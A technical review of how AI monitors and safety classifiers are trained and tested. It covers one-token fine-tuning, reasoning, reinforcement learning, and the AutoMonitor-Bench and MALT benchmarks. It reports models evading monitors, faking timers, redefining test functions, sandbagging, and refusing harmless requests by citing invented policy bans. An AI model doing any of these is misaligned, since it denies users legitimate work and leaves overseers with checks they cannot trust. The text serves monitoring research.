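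Shuffling the data weakened the effect of the verdict training, as this calculation suggests. At all three sizes, monitors trained on all the verdicts and then on the instructions did about as well as monitors trained on the verdicts alone. A further test with increasing amounts of instruction data used only the smallest model. Martin and Roger report separately that the benefit of putting the verdicts first lasted much better in the largest model, but they could not afford to train it several times to compare.

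Multiplying the verdict loss by 125 also worked, even though a verdict then has only about 1/32 of the weight of a 4,000-token response. This was probably enough because the models learned little from the responses. Martin and Roger had replaced the original responses, written by GPT models, with ones each Qwen model wrote itself. A model learns almost nothing from its own unfiltered writing, so training on these responses mostly keeps it near its original behaviour.

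This helps to explain why 800 million tokens of instruction data did so little damage, but it also makes the test favourable. Responses written by another model would teach a new style, and could erase more of what the monitor learned from the verdicts. A developer who follows one-token training with supervised fine-tuning on another model's reports should therefore test the monitor's verdicts again afterwards.

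### Whether reasoning reduces the data needed

By contrast, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found that a safety classifier trained to reason can match one trained only on labels while using far fewer examples. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to give reasoning and labels, and another to give only the labels. To produce the reasoning for training, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, received each conversation with its correct labels and wrote reasoning to support them. Software and a judge model then filtered out reasoning that was repetitive or mentioned the supplied labels.

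The table shows average F1 on safety tests. The scores for the smaller sets are averages over four random samples.

| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Labels only, full dataset | 83.2 |
| Reasoning, 500 examples | 74.6 |
| Reasoning, 1,000 examples | 78.0 |
| Reasoning, 2,500 examples | 82.8 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.0 |
| Reasoning, full dataset | 84.1 |

The classifier trained with reasoning reached its best level at about 5,000 examples, but Sreedhar and colleagues did not train a label-only classifier on the smaller sets. If training on 5,000 labels alone had given 83, reasoning would have almost no advantage in data efficiency. The number of passes through the data also matters. A classifier trained on 500 examples with reasoning reached 82.8 when it made 50 passes instead of five.

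Comparing the number of examples also leaves out how much text each one contains. The reasoning averaged about 300 tokens, so 5,000 examples contain about 1.5 million tokens of reasoning, written by a model with 671 billion parameters. A label takes only a few tokens. Using fewer examples is worth the extra computing if people have to label the data, but it matters less when the labels are already known, as they are when the developer planted the misbehaviour.

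The remaining gap on the full dataset is small, at about one point, but it was 2.3 points in a repeat with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. Sreedhar and colleagues fine-tuned with a single learning rate. Martin and Roger found that one-token training was very sensitive to the learning rate and that the best rate differed between datasets, so tuning the rate separately for the label-only classifier might have closed some of the gap.

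Training on reasoning had a larger advantage when the classifier had to follow custom rules absent from its training data. On this task, a classifier trained on reasoning over the full dataset scored 87.8, compared with 84.5 for one trained on labels alone. This may be related to sticking, since a model that writes out how a rule applies is less likely to ignore it.

In a further experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues trained a classifier with reasoning on half the examples and without it on the other half, using a marker in the prompt to distinguish the two. When it answered without reasoning, it scored 84.7, higher than the classifier trained only on labels. Training with reasoning had therefore improved its immediate verdicts. Martin and Roger found the reverse effect, that training on immediate verdicts improved reasoned ones. The two kinds of training seem to develop a shared ability, and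 a developer may be able to use both.

### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a monitor to reason without giving it written reasoning to copy. The monitor makes several attempts at each transcript, and the reward depends only on the final verdict. *RSafe* (2025) trains a safety classifier this way, with full reward for a correct verdict and none for an incorrect one. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), this has become the dominant way to train judges.

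In the version that Feng and colleagues use, the training signal for attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same transcript. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and six of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a signal of +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and pushes harder against the rarer mistakes. If all eight attempts agree, there is nothing to compare and the monitor learns nothing from that transcript. The method thus contrasts right and wrong judgements by the same model, as DPO does with judgement pairs, but it draws new ones throughout training.

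Martin and Roger compared reinforcement learning with one-token SFT on the same agent transcripts. In reinforcement learning, the monitor made eight attempts at each transcript, and an attempt earned a reward if its score was on the correct side of 50. When both monitors reasoned before answering, the one trained on single tokens did about as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning. The best monitor was trained with one-token SFT first and reinforcement learning second. Martin and Roger caution that they had barely tuned their reinforcement learning, so a better-tuned version might perform best on its own.

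Their reward also gives the monitor no incentive to rank clear cases above doubtful ones, because a harmful transcript earns the same reward with a score of 55 as with 99. One-token SFT does provide that incentive, because its loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct verdict rises.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a trained classifier. Sreedhar and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a classifier on 5,000 examples with reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning using cases that were difficult for it. Average F1 fell by 1.1%, which was the best result from the many settings they tried.

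A monitor that can't yet follow the required format also needs supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because its attempts will otherwise rarely earn a reward. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), an untrained judge of recorded speech often left out required verdicts and got only 13.1% of overall decisions right. Supervised fine-tuning on machine-written judgements raised this to 69.5%. The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning on its verdicts alone, so that it would not keep copying mistakes in the written rationales.

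### What each method costs

The methods need different data and produce different outputs.

| Method | Data for each training transcript | Output for each new transcript |
|---|---|---|
| One-token SFT | A label | One token, which gives a score |
| SFT on filtered reports | A label and a correct report | A full report |
| DPO on judgement pairs | A label, a correct report and an incorrect one | A full report |
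| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | A label and several attempts by the monitor during training | Reasoning and a verdict |

Reasoning makes a monitor slower. In tests by Sreedhar and colleagues, a classifier that gave only labels took 0.019 seconds per conversation on average. Unrestricted reasoning took 171% longer, and a single sentence of reasoning took 35% longer. The classifier limited to one sentence scored 84.1 on the standard safety tests, the same as with full reasoning, but it lost most of full reasoning's advantage on custom rules.

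Reasoning can also make scores less useful at low false-alarm rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama classifier on GuardReasoner's data and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy. But when they set the threshold to wrongly flag at most 1% of safe texts, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

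This happened because the classifier became nearly certain by the end of its reasoning, even when it was wrong. In one example, a model first gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% while reasoning. No threshold can separate this mistake from a correct flag at 99%. Asking the model to state its confidence in words was worse on average. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, stated confidence caught 15.5% of unsafe texts, while the token probability without reasoning caught 30.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

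Martin and Roger's rise in AUC from 0.84 to 0.94 therefore calls for some caution, because AUC may not reflect performance at low false-alarm rates. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning may be the best compromise. On one test for invented answers, Chegini and colleagues caught 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the average.

### What the reviewer loses

A reviewer who gets a score of 0.97 without a report doesn't know whether the agent deleted a test or copied a password, or where in the transcript to look, so they have to read all of it.

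The simplest remedy is to score every transcript with one token and ask for a report only on those above the threshold. If a laboratory monitors 100,000 transcripts and flags 1%, it needs 1,000 reports instead of 100,000. This reduces only the writing, since the monitor still has to read every transcript, and reading may take most of the compute when transcripts are long. The same model can probably write the reports, since Martin and Roger's model scored 0.856 on a test of instruction following after one-token training on cyber conversations, compared with 0.854 before.

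A report requested after the score may not give the real reasons for it, but the same is true of a MoME report, because its verdict comes first. A reviewer trained only on verdicts does, however, miss the training in how to write a report. In the contract experiment by Nayakanti and colleagues, training on bare verdicts produced the more accurate model, but training on filtered reports taught the model to quote more exactly. A developer who wants both could train one model for verdicts and another for reports.

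With reinforcement learning, the monitor still writes some reasoning that the reviewer can read. But a reward for the verdict doesn't check that reasoning, so training can reinforce a false claim that happened to lead to the right verdict. *TraceGuard* (2026), which looks for signs of hidden, planted behaviour in a model's reasoning, found that rewarding the final verdict was not enough to locate the faulty step. It also uses labels for the individual steps, which take more work to produce.

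Feng and colleagues keep a written analysis before the verdict but limit its influence on training. In supervised fine-tuning, each verdict token has four times the weight of an analysis token. In reinforcement learning, the verdict and the surrounding format always get two thirds of the total weight. If the analysis has 300 tokens and the verdict part has 10, the verdict part gets about 12% of the weight in fine-tuning and 67% in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward doesn't check whether the analysis is true. This stage raised the largest classifier's accuracy from 88.4% to 89.5% on their own test, but lowered the mid-sized one's from 89.9% to 89.3%.

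A developer can add a reward for the explanation, but the monitor may learn to exploit it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compared two rewards for explanations that agree with the label. A reward based on matching keywords approached its maximum within six training steps, although the explanations hadn't become consistent with the labels. A language-model judge gave a stricter reward that tracked real improvement. Neither reward measures whether the explanation fits the transcript.

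## Trained monitors on unfamiliar misbehaviour

Developers can only collect training transcripts for the kinds of misbehaviour they already know about. A deployed monitor also encounters other kinds, some of which may come from a model that has learned to evade it. Martin and Roger found that one-token training carried over fairly well from cyberattack conversations to agent transcripts. Results from AutoMonitor-Bench, a benchmark Yang, Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, look much worse, partly because of the threshold.

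### The benchmark

Yang, Hu and colleagues divided their 3,010 test cases into three categories, each half misbehaviour and half benign.

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases) include harmful answers and insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases) consists of cued questions like those in MoME.
- Specification gaming (876 cases) means meeting the letter of a task and not its purpose.

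The gaming cases use tasks from fields such as programming, medicine and incident response, with an added hint at a loophole. One hint is that the system trusts the model's own report of whether the tests passed. Two annotators had to agree that a response was gaming. In one programming task, the model has to find the largest or smallest item in a list using a comparison method, and a counter records each call to that method. A gaming solution might return the right item but compare the values in a way the counter doesn't record.

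Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open models as monitors. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms, but the correlation was −0.54, so a linear trade-off accounts for only about 29% of the variation. The models therefore seem to differ in how well they distinguish misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour, as well as in how readily they raise an alarm. Some models were worse than others on both types of error.

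The output format also changed the error rates. When the monitor had to quote evidence and name a category, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate fell from 36% to 25%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. Qwen3-14B's miss rate also fell, from 30% to 20%, but its false-alarm rate fell slightly too, from 39% to 36%. Comparing a monitor trained to write reports with one that gives only verdicts may therefore measure the effect of the format as well as that of training.

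### Training on one kind and testing on another

Yang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give yes-or-no verdicts, using either all 153,581 training samples or one subset at a time. They left specification gaming out of the training data to see whether a monitor could learn to recognise it from examples of misbehaviour that is easier to produce. The learning rate was 20 times that of the MoME runs, and a full pass through the data took up to about 2,400 updates, compared with about 300 for MoME.

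Training on insecure code cut the miss rate for insecure code from 59% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A monitor trained on cued questions missed little in almost every category, but its false-alarm rates ranged from 64% to 93%. Training on all the data raised the miss rate for specification gaming from 49% to 70%.

They conclude that fine-tuning helps mostly with misbehaviour like that in the training data. They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B and published both error rates for each category. The table gives some of these as percentages, with misses before false alarms. Half the cases are misbehaviour, so the flag rate in the last column can be calculated from the two error rates.

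| Training data | Insecure code | Cued questions | Gaming in code | Flag rate on gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 / 39.5 | 59.6 / 4.9 | 43.3 / 46.6 | 52 |
| Insecure code | 0.3 / 2.9 | 71.1 / 9.3 | 89.9 / 1.0 | 6 |
| Cued questions | 5.6 / 76.3 | 15.7 / 18.1 | 15.2 / 79.0 | 82 |
| All training data | 0.4 / 0.8 | 19.4 / 9.6 | 77.9 / 0.7 | 11 |

Before training, the monitor could barely distinguish gaming solutions from honest ones in code, flagging 57% of the former and 47% of the latter. Training on cued questions raised these figures to 85% and 79%, so the monitor flagged far more solutions without getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

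After training on all the data, by contrast, the monitor flagged 22% of the gaming solutions but only 0.7% of the honest ones, so nearly all its flags were right. Raising the untrained monitor's threshold would probably not have achieved this. If its ROC curve has the usual shape, rising steeply at first and then flattening, it could have caught at most just under 20% of the gaming at the same false-alarm rate, and only if it were certain about a fifth of the gaming and guessed at everything else. Training therefore probably made the monitor better at telling gaming from honest solutions, even though it had never seen this kind of misbehaviour, but also made its threshold much too strict.

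The higher miss rate still matters, because a laboratory that used the monitor's verdicts unchanged would miss more than three quarters of the gaming. A developer might catch some of the missed cases by lowering the threshold for flagging, though this would not help if training had taught the monitor nothing about gaming. Suspicion scores would show how many could be caught this way, but Yang, Hu and colleagues treat monitoring as a yes-or-no decision and leave calibrated scores to future work.

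The training data may partly explain the poor transfer. Insecure code usually contains a recognisable flaw, such as a missing check on user input. A monitor can learn to flag only these flaws, and it would then pass most gaming solutions. On cued questions, as in MoME, a monitor can succeed just by checking the answer, but that check can miss a gaming solution that produces the right output.

What counts as specification gaming varies from task to task. To detect it, a monitor has to infer the task's purpose and recognise that the solution defeats it. Checking a program for security flaws or a sum for errors takes less knowledge of the user's aims, so training on those checks may not teach a monitor to infer what the user wanted.

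It is less clear why training on cued questions raised the flag rate so much. The training set, unlike the test set, doesn't pair each misbehaving response with a benign one. If misbehaviour was more common among the cued questions, the monitor would have learned to flag more often.

Yang, Hu and colleagues mention contrastive training, which would include DPO on judgement pairs, only as something to try later.

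### Planted and natural misbehaviour

Hints about loopholes make it easier to tell gaming from incompetence, but they may also make the gaming easier to spot than it would be if a model found the loophole by itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a similar problem with MALT, a dataset of labelled agent transcripts that it released in October 2025.

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Reviewers confirmed 1,676 examples of the behaviours METR was looking for, but only 171 of these occurred without a prompt asking for them. In 103 of the unprompted runs, the model tried to bypass or ignore the task's constraints, which METR calls generalised reward hacking. The other 1,505 examples are mostly sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR produced them by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse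 certain ones or hold back its answers.

The prompted examples are often obvious. Claude frequently wrote that it had been told to misbehave, so METR had another model edit those passages. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", which no longer mentions the instruction but still openly states the intent. A monitor trained on such transcripts could learn to look for these statements and miss sabotage by a model that doesn't state its intent.

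The natural examples are also biased, because METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a model to classify transcripts. A cheat with an ordinary score and innocent wording could easily have stayed among the 8,229 transcripts that nobody reviewed. METR estimates that about 6% of those, or roughly 490, are wrongly labelled as benign, which is nearly three times the number of confirmed natural examples.

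METR tested general-purpose models as monitors, prompted but not specially trained for the task. The best reached an area under the curve of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, which METR thinks its staff could handle during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

In MALT, the reward hacking is natural and nearly all the sandbagging is prompted, so the difference could arise because natural misbehaviour is easier to detect or because reward hacking is easier to detect than sandbagging. The figure for reward hacking is also imprecise, since with 103 examples, sampling error alone is about six percentage points in either direction.

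Monitors also missed some blatant cases. An agent that had to make a program run faster replaced the clock with one that made the program's running time look a thousand times shorter. It described this in a comment as a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

Ordinary use may be a better source of natural misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real coding-agent transcripts from a public dataset. The transcripts aren't staged, but someone still has to identify which ones contain misbehaviour before using them to measure how much a monitor misses.

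### When a model trains against the monitor

New kinds of misbehaviour can also arise when developers use a monitor's verdict as a reward. Training then reinforces whatever the monitor approves, including what it approves by mistake. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, this led to cheating that no longer appeared in the chain of thought.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring an answer with judges that score it immediately. The judges were Qwen3 models of different sizes, trained to predict the scores from 0 to 9 given by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. The reasoning judges also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

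The two types of trained judge were nearly equal on ordinary test answers. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a four-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Liu, Yu and colleagues then used the judges' scores to train three other models, and all three learned to get nearly the maximum reward.

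The gold standard's scores for models trained against judges without reasoning rose at first, then fell sharply, while the models' own judges kept rewarding them. Its scores kept rising for models trained against the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges. Agreement on the ordinary test did not predict this difference. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria for each question raised its agreement to 89.7, but the models trained against it still learned to exploit it.

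The high scores from the gold standard were misleading too. A Llama model trained against the smaller reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When a user asked for an essay on habits for success, its response cited a made-up platform ban on essays. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b even after Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote that model's instructions to warn about it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the Llama model's output above Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative writing tasks on a public benchmark.

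The judges may also have picked up the gold standard's weaknesses by copying its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without copying that reasoning, led to models that fooled the judge but not the gold standard. This suggests that if a monitor is trained on another model's reports, that model is a poor choice to check the monitor, because the same outputs may deceive both.

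Software can determine whether a model misbehaved when the misbehaviour leaves a definite trace. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. They penalised it when a monitor flagged its output, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. One monitor was an activation probe and the other was a much larger Qwen model with a prompt, each with a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. With either monitor, most runs still ended with the model cheating.

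Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as the real monitors, which had similar or higher accuracy before training. The model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because they follow patterns, which random errors do not.

The rewards show how much this matters. A successful cheat earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. With the 90% monitor, the average was

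$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

The model solved only about a third of the problems, so an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average, which was still more than a cheat earned. Suppose a real monitor also catches 90% of cheats at first, but the model learns to write cheats that the monitor misses half the time. A cheat then earns 2.0 on average, and training will favour it. At these rewards, cheating earns more than an honest attempt once the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheats.

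Some of the new habits were simple. With the language-model monitor, 29% of cheating solutions included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor, and 21% printed labelled test results, also compared with 5%. Each habit was only weakly related to the monitor's errors, so neither explains much of the evasion by itself.

A second monitor wouldn't necessarily have caught what the first missed. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other language models that weren't used in training. Stronger monitors lost less accuracy during training, although all four had performed similarly beforehand.

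Weak or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating. Strong penalties reduced it but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers.

These experiments used one small model that didn't write a chain of thought. Neither study tested a monitor trained on judgement pairs, so they provide no evidence on whether such a monitor would be easier or harder to evade.

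### Testing a trained monitor

A sound test needs questions that the monitor hasn't seen in training, which MoME's random split didn't ensure. AutoMonitor-Bench may not ensure it either, because it separates training and test data by solution rather than by question.

The test should also hold out each kind of misbehaviour from training in turn, because results on a single unfamiliar kind can be misleading. After training on insecure code, the Qwen3-8B monitor wrongly flagged 26% of benign answers to potentially harmful questions, but only 1% of honest solutions to the coding tasks with loopholes.

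Tests of a monitor need to vary the monitored model separately from the type of misbehaviour. In AutoMonitor-Bench, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses to cued questions, while GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 wrote the gaming responses. Some of the monitor's difficulty with gaming may therefore come from the unfamiliar writing of different models. To separate the two effects, a developer could test the monitor on familiar misbehaviour by a new model, and on new misbehaviour by a model whose responses were in the training data.

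The developer should set one threshold on separate benign transcripts, use it for every kind of misbehaviour, and report both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Two monitors that both start with 5% false alarms can have different false alarm rates on unfamiliar material. If one misses 60% of the misbehaviour with 1% false alarms and the other misses 40% with 12%, the miss rates alone don't show which is better.

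Small test sets can't confirm low false-alarm rates. Measuring a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 benign transcripts. If a laboratory can accept only one false alarm in a thousand, it would have to run the monitor on about 3,000 benign transcripts without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the monitor meets the limit.

A developer who plans to use the monitor's verdicts as a reward should also train a model against it, then measure again how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. This works best with a loophole like the one in Wong and colleagues' programming problems, where software can tell whether the model cheated. Another language model can't check this reliably, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both rewarded a model for refusing to write essays.
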